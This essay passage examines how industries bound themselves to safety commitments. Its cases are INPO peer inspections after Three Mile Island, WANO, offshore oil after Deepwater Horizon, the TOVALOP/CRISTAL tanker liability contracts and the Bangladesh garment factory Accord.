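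West Germany accepted the High Authority while foreign powers still controlled its industry, so sharing control with other states was an improvement. A firm or state that nobody controls would be giving up some of its independence. The United States wanted the plan to succeed and had influence over all six governments through its aid and its troops. In 1954 it lent the High Authority $100 million. Rivals that distrust one another today may have no such patron, or the patron may be one of the rivals.

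Each member also expected to get more coal and steel from the free trade and modern plants that were the Community's main purpose. Parties to a safety agreement, by contrast, usually have to spend more or produce less. When the High Authority asked governments to restrict output in 1959, they refused.

The Community's treaty let the High Authority pay for research into workers' safety but gave it no power to set safety standards, even for mines. On 8 August 1956, a fire at the Bois du Cazier colliery in Marcinelle, Belgium, killed 262 men, more than half of them Italian. The Community already had inspectors, a court and its own income, so it could have enforced common rules if the governments had wanted them. In 1957 the governments set up a mine safety commission that could study accidents and propose measures, but each government kept the right to reject its advice.

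## American nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In 1979 the American companies that ran nuclear reactors accepted outside inspectors whose findings had consequences, which European governments had refused to do for their coal mines. Within months of the accident at Three Mile Island, every one of these companies had joined the new Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO has no legal power over its members, but in 1988 it helped force out the leaders of a large utility in Philadelphia.

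### The accident and the Kemeny Commission

On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island's second reactor. The reactor shut itself down, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling because they believed the system held too much water, and about half the core melted.

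Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had already made much the same mistake in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open and they reduced the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they found the open valve after about twenty minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, urged the company to warn its other customers, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. Only a few specialists knew about the near-miss, and nobody in the industry was responsible for spreading such news.

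President Carter appointed the twelve-member President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety* reported that the operators' training had met the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, but that Kemeny's commission thought those rules "shallow". The commission concluded that obeying regulations did not guarantee safety and that the industry must "set and police its own standards of excellence". It also wanted strict government standards.

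The utilities announced their plan for an institute that summer, before the commission finished its work. The commission's October report named INPO as a possible vehicle for the new standards, and INPO began work in December. The commission therefore strengthened a plan the companies had already made for their own reasons. The NRC had stopped issuing operating licences, and the commission came close to recommending a halt to new construction. Executives could also see what an accident might cost them. Cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $1 billion, of which the owner's property insurance paid $300 million.

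In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), Joseph Rees argues that the companies united against "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities". Officials told him that each utility had behaved like an "independent barony" before the accident. The book's title refers to the utilities' shared reputation.

According to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, Rees sorted the Kemeny recommendations into four themes: management involvement, normative systems, learning from experience and professionalism. A normative system here is a shared understanding of the safety responsibilities of each job. INPO took much of this approach from the US Navy's nuclear submarines. Its first president, Dennis Wilkinson, had commanded the Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine.

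### Inspection by colleagues

INPO's main work is evaluating each plant, which it did about every 17 months in 1991 and every two years by 2010. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter in the report of the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes the procedure. A team of about 20 people spends two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing and reviewing its report. A third of the team are permanent INPO staff. Another third are on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months. The rest join for that one visit and may not work for the company under inspection.

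The inspectors watch crews handle emergencies on a simulator and look at maintenance, training and how managers respond to mistakes. They avoid checklists, which would encourage a plant to do only what is on the list. INPO's standards are higher than the NRC's, but operators may choose how to meet them, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors.

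INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, usually in November, its president meets the chief executives in a private room and tells them every site's grade. In 2010 there were 26 chief executives and 66 sites, of which about 40% had a 1, 40–50% had a 2, and 10–15% had a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it at the meeting. At the dinner for all the guests, INPO names only the plants with a 1, an honour that one former chief nuclear officer compared to an Academy Award.

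The private meeting also puts pressure on one executive personally, whereas the loss from an accident is shared. The other executives know enough about reactors to recognize a weak excuse, and because they share a reputation, they have reason to press one another to improve. They may also offer to lend staff to the struggling plant.

INPO also studies incidents at every plant and warns the other plants about those that could happen again elsewhere. Such a warning might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO's work cost $99 million in 2010, or slightly less than $1 million for each American reactor. Operators pay according to how many reactors they own. INPO matches industry salaries, so it can hire experts whom a government agency would struggle to afford.

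### The insurer, the regulator and the shared bill

Besides avoiding embarrassment, executives have a financial reason to seek good grades from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, charges sites with good grades less. It covers damage to a plant and part of the cost of buying electricity from elsewhere while a reactor is out of action.

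NEIL also requires its customers to be active members of INPO or to show that they have equivalent oversight. No operator has ever left INPO. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, if one did, NEIL's board would quickly discuss withdrawing the operator's insurance. This makes membership a binding commitment for any single operator. But the operators control both bodies, so they could relax the terms if enough of them agreed.

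James Ellis, a retired admiral who was INPO's president in 2010, listed numerical grades, confidentiality, "industry pressure" and insurance rates among the means of holding operators to account. He also listed independence from the regulator, but INPO depends on the regulator's power. INPO cannot fine an operator or close a plant, but the NRC can do both, and INPO tells it about serious problems at particular plants. Rees also thought peer pressure worked partly because everyone knew the NRC could step in.

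Operators also share liability for harm to the public. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each must buy a fixed amount of private insurance. Since 1975 the law has also required every operator to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds that amount. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, put the total cover at about $660 million, with $160 million from private insurance and $5 million from each of about 100 reactors.

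That $5 million is too small to explain why the utilities founded INPO. A long shutdown or a ban on new reactors would have cost them far more. In 1988 Congress raised the contribution to $63 million per reactor, and it is now roughly $160 million, which brings the total cover to about $16 billion. Shared liability is therefore a stronger reason to care about other companies' reactors than it was when INPO began. The law also limits what operators pay, so the company that causes an accident does not pay for damage above that total.

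### Peach Bottom

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that standards were declining at Peach Bottom, Philadelphia Electric's two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania. A year later they gave it a grade of 5. Zack Pate, INPO's president, wrote to the company's chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", sent a team to check on progress and met the company's two top executives privately. In October 1986 the plant's grade improved to 4. The NRC was also worried, and its chairman raised the matter in person that November.

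None of this was enough. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), an NRC regional office received a report on 24 March 1987 that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, and the NRC ordered the plant to shut down a week later. Witnesses later told the company's investigators about video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and about one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

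Accounts differ on who brought about the shutdown. *Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's warnings, but Pate wrote in January 1988 that engineers from General Electric had alerted the NRC. Philadelphia Electric had hired them to improve the operators' conduct, and they had first complained to its managers without success. Pate's version is more convincing because he had no reason to play down INPO's part. It also fits the NRC's own explanation in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988), which traced the order to information the NRC received that month.

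INPO had more influence after the shutdown. At Philadelphia Electric's request, it formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. In August 1987 the company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. Pate told a committee of the company's board that the improvements were unlikely to last, because the main problem lay at headquarters. In September INPO's inspectors gave the plant another 5.

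Pate then wrote the board committee a twelve-page letter dated 11 January 1988. He called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and pointed out that workers and managers at the plant had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters had. He also asked the company to send copies to NEIL, to the plant's other owners and to the NRC.

John Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January and wrote that it raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group, and the chief executive also left that year.

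The NRC fined the company $1.25 million, then a record, and proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, mostly for changes to the plant and replacement electricity, the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported.

The Peach Bottom case became famous in the industry as proof of INPO's power, but it also shows how little INPO could do alone. *Changing Business as Usual* states that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, yet Peach Bottom ran for another fifteen months after INPO first gave it a 5. INPO's private criticism achieved little until the NRC stopped the company from earning money from the plant.

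INPO did, however, tell the company's board that its senior managers had failed, a judgement the NRC was poorly equipped to make. GAO's *Preventing Problem Plants Requires More Effective NRC Action* later criticised the NRC for having no process to ensure that operators employed competent managers. It also found that the NRC often relied on operators' promises and let long-standing problems continue.

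### Performance since 1980

American reactors have improved greatly since INPO began. They produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, according to the US Energy Information Administration, and have stayed at around 90% since. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. NRC figures show that the combined radiation dose of all the workers at an average reactor fell from about 790 person-rem in 1980 to 330 in 1990 and 120 in 2000. (A person-rem is one rem, a unit of radiation dose, received by one person.)

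A plant that runs steadily has fewer of the sudden disturbances that can lead to an accident, although output is not itself a measure of safety. No American power reactor has suffered a meltdown since 1979, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because meltdowns are rare. The country has had about 100 reactors for some 45 years, or 4,500 reactor-years. If each reactor had a one in 1,000 chance of a meltdown per year, the chance of having none over that period would have been only about 1%. At one in 10,000, it would have been about 64%. The record therefore makes a risk of one in 1,000 very unlikely, but it is too short to distinguish one in 10,000 from one in 100,000.

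INPO's share of the credit is harder to establish because every American operator joined at about the same time, so researchers have no outside group to compare with its members. They can compare the industry before and after 1979, but much else changed after the accident. The NRC placed more inspectors at the plants and demanded better control rooms and training. Operators gained experience, and plant owners closed some of the worst reactors. Output also rose fastest in the 1990s, more than ten years after INPO's founding, perhaps because INPO gained authority after Peach Bottom or because companies were preparing for competition in the electricity market.

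The economist Catherine Hausman could study the effect of competition on safety in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) because only some plants were exposed to it. From the late 1990s, utilities whose prices the government controlled sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which sold electricity at market prices. Hausman compared the change in safety at those reactors with the change at the others over the same period. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, such as INPO membership.

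Some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman found that safety improved after the sales and that the reactors generated more electricity. Her summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, was more cautious, concluding that safety had not become worse and might have improved. Her explanation is that a company selling at market prices loses money whenever an incident stops its reactor. If she is right, the profit motive produced some of the later improvement. Her study cannot show how those owners would have behaved without INPO.

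The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* argues that whatever safety culture the industry had began with the protesters who fought new plants and learned enough engineering to find their faults. Tougher regulation followed the accident, but according to the article, a Republican Congress attacked it in the 1990s. Wolak and Taylor, who studied nuclear power for lessons about banking, credit INPO with close monitoring and strong incentives. They also warn that restructuring of the electricity industry has put new strain on its owners' financial interests. When INPO began, most of its members were local monopolies that could pass the cost of safety on to their customers.

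### The case against INPO

INPO keeps its reports and grades from the public. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the NRC for copies of some INPO reports under the Freedom of Information Act. In August 1992 a federal appeals court ruled by seven votes to four that the NRC could withhold information that a business had supplied voluntarily and would not normally publish, as the Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) explains.

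INPO officials told GAO that publicity would make staff less candid with inspectors. They also argued that a company worried about its public image would become defensive and aim only to meet the legal minimum. This is plausible, since INPO relies on workers admitting mistakes to colleagues from rival firms. But the people who live near a plant can't learn its grade. Peach Bottom's neighbours did not know in 1986 that the industry's own inspectors had put it in the lowest category.

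INPO's closeness to the regulator has also drawn criticism. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had left the industry to regulate itself. But by 1991, GAO had found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. NRC inspectors had to read the evaluations but were not to keep them or base regulatory action on them.

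The General Accounting Office (GAO) found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had left some work to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In 1982 the NRC cut its special inspections of plant management from ten the year before to between three and six a year, because INPO was doing similar work. Over the two years before GAO's report, it also decided about a dozen times not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the operators. The NRC issued about 90 notices a year, so it withheld roughly one in sixteen. Operators received the information in each case but the public did not, and GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway.

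INPO and the NRC also quarrelled. Energy Daily's *Industry slams NRC interference, Selin orders IG review* reports that INPO accused the NRC's regional staff of meddling in the management of many plants, and that the agency's chairman asked for an independent investigation. The dispute suggests that the NRC's staff did not simply defer to INPO, but it also shows that INPO sometimes spoke for the industry against its regulator. The Union of Concerned Scientists has asked whether INPO can judge operators impartially when they fund it.

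The most damaging evidence came from Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the valve had stuck in 1977. In March 2002 workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through some 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the highly pressurised cooling water. The acid had been eating into the lid for years, but inspectors from INPO and the NRC had visited repeatedly without finding the damage. The NRC had also agreed to let the plant run for several weeks past the date it first set for an inspection.

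The regulator had more power than INPO and missed the same hole, as INPO's defenders can point out, but a second set of inspectors adds little protection if it overlooks the same fault as the first. The owner, whose plant stayed shut for two years, later accepted that it had put production ahead of safety. That failing is difficult for INPO to detect because its mission is to promote reliability as well as safety, and a plant that puts off repairs can look reliable for years. INPO responded by making every operator check for similar damage and by publishing principles of safety culture in 2004.

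### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

People have proposed copying the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in fields as different as banking and AI. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025), for example, draws lessons from it for AI companies. The nuclear industry itself made the first important copy. In response to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments adopted two conventions and plant operators formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which first met in Moscow in May 1989.

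Operators in other countries had the same reason to cooperate as American operators. As the American Academy of Arts & Sciences observes, a serious accident anywhere would affect the prospects of nuclear power everywhere. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) brought together almost every company and state agency that ran a nuclear power station, including those in the Soviet bloc. Its early exchange visits let Soviet and Western staff see one another's plants while the Cold War was ending. WANO has a central office in London and regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Its members inspect one another much as members of the American Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) do.

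WANO had fewer ways to make a member act on a bad report. No single regulator backed it, and no insurer covered all its members and made WANO membership a condition of coverage. Some members were branches of governments, which cared less about premiums. Peer reviews were voluntary at first, and the regional centres did not all apply the same standards.

The operator of Fukushima Daiichi in Japan belonged to WANO when a tsunami caused three of the plant's reactors to melt down in March 2011. Later that year, WANO's members agreed to be reviewed every four years instead of every six, and to broaden the reviews to cover more topics, including preparations for severe accidents.

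### Offshore oil after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven men died, and oil flowed into the sea for nearly three months. The government stopped deepwater drilling across the Gulf, which also hurt companies that had no part in the accident. That August, Pate and Ellis told the presidential commission how the nuclear industry had changed, as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports. William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said he favoured a similar body "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010).

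There was good reason to think the industry could do better. *Changing Business as Usual* counts 79 accidents between 1996 and 2009 in which companies lost control of a well in the American part of the Gulf. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission blamed differences in regulation and working culture.

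The commission recommended a safety institute with inspectors on loan from the companies, like INPO's, and insisted that it be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API). API wrote the industry's technical standards, which the government often adopted as regulations. But API was also the industry's main lobbyist, and for years it had opposed a rule that would have required every company to run a full safety management system. Industry representatives told the commission that API's standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator", a level almost any operator could meet.

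The industry put its new body, the Center for Offshore Safety, inside API anyway. Founded in Houston in 2011, the centre shares good practice, publishes combined figures on its members' safety and accredits the auditors who check their management systems. The government had made those systems compulsory after the spill and later required independent audits, so the centre's work has some legal force. But it does not send teams of rivals to grade each company or present the results to a meeting of chief executives.

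Part of the difficulty came from the nature of the oil business. Reactors stay in one place and use a few designs, while drilling rigs move between wells with different geology, and several contractors may work on each one. Oil companies also guard their technology from one another and fear antitrust lawsuits. These obstacles were serious but perhaps not decisive, since the nuclear utilities had also been fragmented before 1979. Many oil executives seem not to have accepted that they shared a problem. The Oil & Gas Journal supposed that most companies "probably bristled" at the finding that their safety culture needed to improve.

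Oil companies also faced weaker financial pressure. The largest can pay for most accidents themselves, so no insurer has as much influence over them as NEIL has over reactor owners. The law did not require BP's competitors to contribute to its bill of more than $60 billion. It also capped an offshore operator's liability for most economic damage at $75 million, unless the operator had been grossly negligent or had broken a regulation. Congress considered raising the cap after the spill but gave up when smaller companies said they could not afford the insurance.

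The companies did act together where the government left them little choice. In July 2010, four of the largest committed $1 billion to a joint company that would keep equipment ready to contain the next blowout. The government soon began requiring operators to show they had access to such equipment before they could drill in deep water. Smaller operators could comply by paying for access to the joint company's equipment or to a cheaper rival system.

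The government could have used the same power to create an oil industry equivalent of INPO. It manages the seabed for the public, and the commission pointed out that the government could require companies to join a safety institute before drilling there, but it never did. It had also lifted the ban on deepwater drilling in October 2010, three months before the commission published its report, giving up its strongest means of pressing the whole industry to accept inspection.

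## Enforceable contracts between firms: oil tankers and clothing factories

In 1969 seven oil companies agreed to pay for spills from their tankers even if nobody could prove them at fault. This was a stricter commitment than the one oil companies rejected four decades later, when they declined to let rivals grade their safety after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. In 2013 clothing brands signed a contract that let trade unions take them to arbitration over unsafe factories in Bangladesh. Both contracts followed disasters, so they are better evidence of how rival firms can bind themselves than of what they would agree to after a near-miss.

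### The bill for the Torrey Canyon

On 18 March 1967 the Torrey Canyon, one of the first supertankers, ran aground off Cornwall carrying Kuwaiti crude oil. The ship broke up over the next twelve days, and the oil polluted the coasts of south-west England, the Channel Islands and Brittany. The British and French governments had little legal help in recovering their cleanup costs. The owner asked an American court to limit its liability to the value of what remained of the ship, a lifeboat worth $50. The governments obtained £3 million in 1969, but only after seizing a sister ship.

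Britain pressed the UN's shipping agency to consider changing the law. Meanwhile, the oil and shipping industries worked on their own scheme (ITOPF, *Celebrating 50 years*, 2018). In December 1968 the industry founded ITOPF, the International Tanker Owners Pollution Federation, to run the scheme.

The companies may have wanted such a scheme before the Torrey Canyon ran aground. In *Pollution at Sea*, a book on the law of marine pollution, a contributor recalls listening to two oil executives discuss over breakfast how urgently a voluntary scheme was needed. They hoped it would dissuade countries with exposed coasts, such as South Africa, from passing their own laws. The contributor concluded that these discussions had begun before the wreck. If so, the companies were already worried about regulation, and the disaster made an existing idea more urgent.

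### Who paid for a spill

The seven companies (BP, Esso, Gulf, Mobil, Shell, Standard Oil and Texaco) published the Tanker Owners' Voluntary Agreement Concerning Liability for Oil Pollution, or TOVALOP, on 7 January 1969. It required the owner of a tanker that spilled oil to remove the oil or repay governments for reasonable clean-up costs, up to a limit that rose with the size of the ship. A government did not have to prove that the owner was at fault, and it could go to arbitration if the owner refused to pay. Owners joined voluntarily, but once they were members they could not choose which spills to pay for.

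Members also had to insure themselves against these claims. Most did so through protection and indemnity clubs, which are mutual insurers that shipowners run for themselves. ITOPF acknowledges that the agreement would have failed without the clubs and the independent tanker owners, who needed many hours of persuasion. Insurance made the promise believable, because a company that owned a single ship might otherwise have gone bankrupt before paying. It also made careful owners share the cost of a careless owner's spill.

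In January 1971 the oil companies added a second contract, CRISTAL, under which the owners of the cargo paid for damage above the shipowner's share. Cristal Limited's *Contract Regarding A Supplement To Tanker Liability For Oil Pollution* gives the terms for CRISTAL's last three years, 1994 to 1997. Its limits are in special drawing rights (SDR), a unit of the International Monetary Fund then worth about $1.40. For a tanker of up to 5,000 tons, the shipowner paid the first 3 million SDR, and CRISTAL could then raise the total to 32 million SDR. For each additional ton, the shipowner's limit rose by 420 SDR and the limit on the total by 652 SDR, until the tanker reached about 140,000 tons.

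| Size of tanker | Shipowner pays first | CRISTAL could add | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tons | 3 million SDR | 29 million SDR | 32 million SDR |
| 50,000 tons | 21.9 million SDR | 39.4 million SDR | 61.3 million SDR |
| 140,000 tons or more | 59.7 million SDR | 60.3 million SDR | 120 million SDR |

Each oil company contributed according to how much oil it had received by sea in the previous calendar year. A company that received a tenth of the members' oil paid a tenth of each call for money, whether or not its own shipments had been safe. This gave every member some interest in the others' choice of ships, much as shared liability does among American reactor owners. But it did not reward a company for hiring better ships than its rivals.

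Victims of a spill could not sue under CRISTAL. The members owed duties only to one another and to Cristal Limited, the company that ran the fund and alone decided whether a claim was valid. The contract was enforceable because the other oil companies could take a member to the English courts if it did not pay its share, and they had good reason to, since they would have had to make up the difference. A member could leave on six months' notice but still had to pay for spills that had happened while it belonged.

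### Refusing to hire outsiders' ships

TOVALOP took effect in October 1969, once owners of half the world's tanker tonnage had joined. Six months later, owners of 80% had joined. By 1977 the scheme covered 98% of the tanker fleet outside the communist countries and some ships from the Eastern bloc, according to a conference paper from ITOPF, *TOVALOP/CRISTAL. where we are and where we are going* (1977).

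The founders could put pressure on other shipowners because they owned much of the oil that moved by sea. They ran many tankers themselves and chartered others from independent owners, who depended on this business for income. An oil company could therefore make membership a condition of hire. Exxon's standard charter still required membership in 1997, when the company proposed replacing this requirement with a promise that the shipowner belonged to ITOPF. The American Club's *Circular No. 2/97* (1997) gave shipowners the new wording.

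Those charter terms date from the end of the scheme, so they do not prove that fear of losing business caused the rush to join in 1969 and 1970. The clubs' decision to cover TOVALOP claims also made joining easier, and some ports later demanded a TOVALOP certificate before admitting a tanker. But the threat to refuse ships outside the scheme must have become more believable as membership grew. An oil company that rejected those ships when they made up half the world's tonnage would have had trouble moving its oil, but by 1977 it could reject them with almost no difficulty. The trade measures in the Montreal Protocol also became stronger as more members joined.

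### From contract to treaty

Marchand (2017) explains that governments were negotiating treaties on the same subject while the companies were drafting their contracts. The Civil Liability Convention of 1969 made shipowners liable, and the Fund Convention of 1971 set up an international fund to which companies receiving oil would contribute. The companies intended their contracts to fill the gap until enough countries had ratified these treaties, which came into force in 1975 and 1978.

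Ratification was slow, and the contracts lasted much longer than their founders had expected. In June 1978, after three years of research and 18 months of negotiation, the members rewrote both contracts to match the treaties more closely (Bessemer Clark, in *The Future of TOVALOP*). They raised the limits on compensation in 1987. When the spilled cargo belonged to a member, CRISTAL also repaid members for their contributions to the treaty fund. Companies in countries that had ratified the Fund Convention could therefore share that cost with rivals elsewhere, which reduced their reason to oppose the treaty at home.

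Revised versions of both treaties came into force in May 1996, with much higher limits for shipowners. The boards of ITOPF and Cristal Limited had already decided not to renew the three-year terms that were due to end on 20 February 1997. Gard's *TOVALOP/ITOPF/CRISTAL* (1996) told the insurer's shipowners that ITOPF's members had voted on 6 November 1996 to end the rest of TOVALOP on 20 February as well. Oil & Gas Journal's *Hole appears in tanker spill cover* (1997) reported that owners thought the contracts were no longer necessary or worth their cost. It also quoted a warning from Sedgwick, an insurer, that nobody could be sure what would happen after the next few spills.

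From then on, as The Swedish Club's *Rule 33 Membership of ITOPF* explains, victims had to rely on the treaties. Countries that had not ratified them lost a source of compensation and could do nothing to keep it. The contracts had lasted 28 and 26 years, well beyond the alarm over the Torrey Canyon, but the companies could agree to end them at any time. The industry used contracts again in 2006, when shipowners and their insurers signed two agreements that adjusted how they and the oil companies shared costs under the treaties.

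Both contracts mainly covered paying for spills rather than preventing them. Medium and large tanker spills fell from an average of about 79 a year in the 1970s to fewer than seven in the 2010s, according to ITOPF, but rules on how tankers are built and operated also changed over that time.

### The Bangladesh Accord

The contract that followed the Rana Plaza collapse focused on prevention. The eight-storey building near Dhaka housed several factories that made clothes for foreign brands. On 23 April 2013 large cracks appeared in its walls, but managers ordered the workers back the next morning and the building collapsed. Auditors working for foreign buyers had earlier visited some of the factories without checking whether the building was sound.

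Two international trade union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh on 15 May, three weeks after the Rana Plaza collapse. They could act quickly because they already had a draft. Labour groups had proposed a similar agreement after earlier factory fires, and two companies, PVH and Tchibo, had accepted it in 2012, but it needed four companies to take effect. After the collapse, about 200 brands and retailers from more than 20 countries joined the Accord, which covered over 1,600 suppliers, according to Covington (2018), a law firm that later represented the unions.

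Fashion brands rarely own the factories that make their clothes, so the Accord enforced its safety rules through the brands' orders. Inspectors independent of the brands and the factories checked each building's structure, wiring and fire safety. The Accord published each factory's results by name, with deadlines for repairs. If a factory still refused to make the repairs after warnings, every signatory had to stop buying from it, so the factory could not replace one signatory's orders with another's.

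Paton (2021) reported in *Fears for Bangladesh garment workers as safety agreement nears an end* that by 2021 nearly 200 factories had lost contracts in this way, and others had corrected more than 120,000 hazards. Paton lists factory owners among the signatories, but the court that administered the later disputes describes the Accord as a contract between brands and unions, so the owners had to obey rules they had not signed.

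The brands paid for the inspections and training, with larger buyers contributing more, up to $500,000 a year each. They also had to agree on terms with their suppliers that made repairs affordable, such as higher prices or loans. Disputes went first to a committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives and a chair from the International Labour Organization. Either party could then go to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the award.

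### Two cases in The Hague

The unions used the arbitration clause against one brand in July 2016 and another that October. IndustriALL reported that they accused both brands of failing to make suppliers finish repairs on time and failing to make the repairs affordable. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) describes what followed. The court is an intergovernmental body in The Hague that administers disputes but leaves the decisions to arbitrators.

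A tribunal of three arbitrators was in place by February 2017. In September it ruled that it had jurisdiction and that the unions' claims could proceed. It also kept the brands' names secret but allowed some basic information about the cases to be made public. A hearing on the merits was due in March 2018, but one brand settled in December 2017 and the other in January. By late June both had done what their settlements required, and the tribunal closed the cases in July.

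The second brand paid $2.3 million, as IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* announced. Rushe (2018) reported in *Unions reach $2.3m settlement on Bangladesh textile factory safety* that $2 million of this was for repairs at more than 150 factories and the rest was for the unions. The repair money came to at most about $13,000 per factory, which would cover only a small part of the cost of strengthening a building or installing sprinklers. The first settlement also provided money for repairs, and the two settlements together covered well over 200 factories.

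Because both brands settled, the arbitrators never decided how much a brand must do to make repairs affordable. The secrecy protected the brands' reputations, and customers could not tell them apart from signatories that had kept their promises. Even so, the cases made two companies pay for repairs they were accused of neglecting. Few unions could afford such litigation routinely. Covington represented the two unions in these cases without charge, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases*.

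The first Accord left some procedural questions open, so the parties had to agree on the rules and seat of arbitration after the disputes began. A new version that took effect in May 2018 named The Hague as the seat and the Permanent Court of Arbitration as the administrator, so brands would have less room to delay future cases.

### The Alliance

Most large North American retailers stayed out of the Accord. Gap asked for changes to the arbitration clause because it feared lawsuits in American courts. In July 2013 Gap, Walmart, Target and others founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which Paton calls the less constraining of the two agreements.

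The Alliance also inspected factories, published results, trained workers and dropped suppliers that would not make repairs. The main difference was that unions did not sign its agreement and could not take a member to arbitration, so a company that neglected its suppliers' repairs answered only to the other companies and to a board on which companies held many of the seats.

The Alliance disbanded in 2018, at the end of its five-year term, and some of its members continued inspections through a smaller organisation. The Accord continued under its new contract. Its enforceability may help explain why it lasted longer, but the two groups also differed in other ways. For example, European brands faced stronger unions at home, which may have made them more willing to renew.

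### Handover and renewal

The Accord has nearly lapsed more than once. In 2018 a Bangladeshi court ordered it to close its Dhaka office, and in 2019 the Accord agreed with the manufacturers' association to transfer its inspections to a local body, the Ready-Made Garments Sustainability Council. Brands, labour groups and factory owners each hold six of the council's 18 board seats.

The brands' contract with the unions was due to expire on 31 May 2021. Ten days earlier, the unions walked out of talks on a replacement. The parties extended the contract by three months just before it expired, and on 1 September the International Accord replaced it. The new agreement kept the brands' promises enforceable even though the council now carried out the inspections in Bangladesh. It also allowed the signatories to extend the system to other countries, beginning with Pakistan in January 2023.

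In September 2026 the International Accord had 300 signatories, its highest number so far (Lawler, 2026, *300 apparel brands and retails sign the International Accord*). At the end of August its Bangladesh agreement covered 1,759 factories with 2.8 million workers. Factories had completed an average of 81% of the required repairs, but hundreds still had unresolved hazards, according to *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* (Textalks, 2026). The agreement was due to expire on 31 December 2026, and the parties were preparing to negotiate its renewal.

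The signatories renewed the Pakistan agreement from January 2026, and at the end of that year it will extend automatically until the end of 2029, according to FashionUnited's *Fashion brands reaffirm support for Pakistan Accord for factory safety* (2026). Its continuation therefore no longer depends on a last-minute deal.

A brand can still leave when its commitment expires. Hugo Boss, one of the first signatories in Pakistan, did not renew in 2026 and said it would continue its own audits. Campaigners then publicised blocked emergency exits and other hazards at eight factories linked to the company. In October it announced that it would return in January 2027 (Textalks, *Hugo Boss to rejoin Pakistan accord in January 2027*, 2026). No arbitrator could have made Hugo Boss renew. The campaigners, who could point to published inspection results and to competitors that had stayed, probably changed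 its mind.

### Who pays and who decides

Factory owners have objected that brands demand safer buildings while still pressing for low prices. The Accord addressed this by requiring brands to make repairs affordable, and both arbitrations centred on that duty. The duty was weaker in practice than it appeared, because the contract set no minimum price and the factories, which were not parties to it, could not enforce the duty themselves. They depended on the unions, whose main concern was the workers. A brand could also move its orders to another factory after the repairs, leaving the owner with the debt.

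Owners have also complained of foreign control. Paton reported that in 2021 Miran Ali, a vice president of the manufacturers' association, welcomed the end of a regime of "foreigners coming and prescribing what Bangladeshis have to do". The complaint has since spread to Pakistan. Naqvi (2026) argues in *Who Controls Pakistan’s Factories?* that the country must balance international safety standards against national oversight and export competitiveness.

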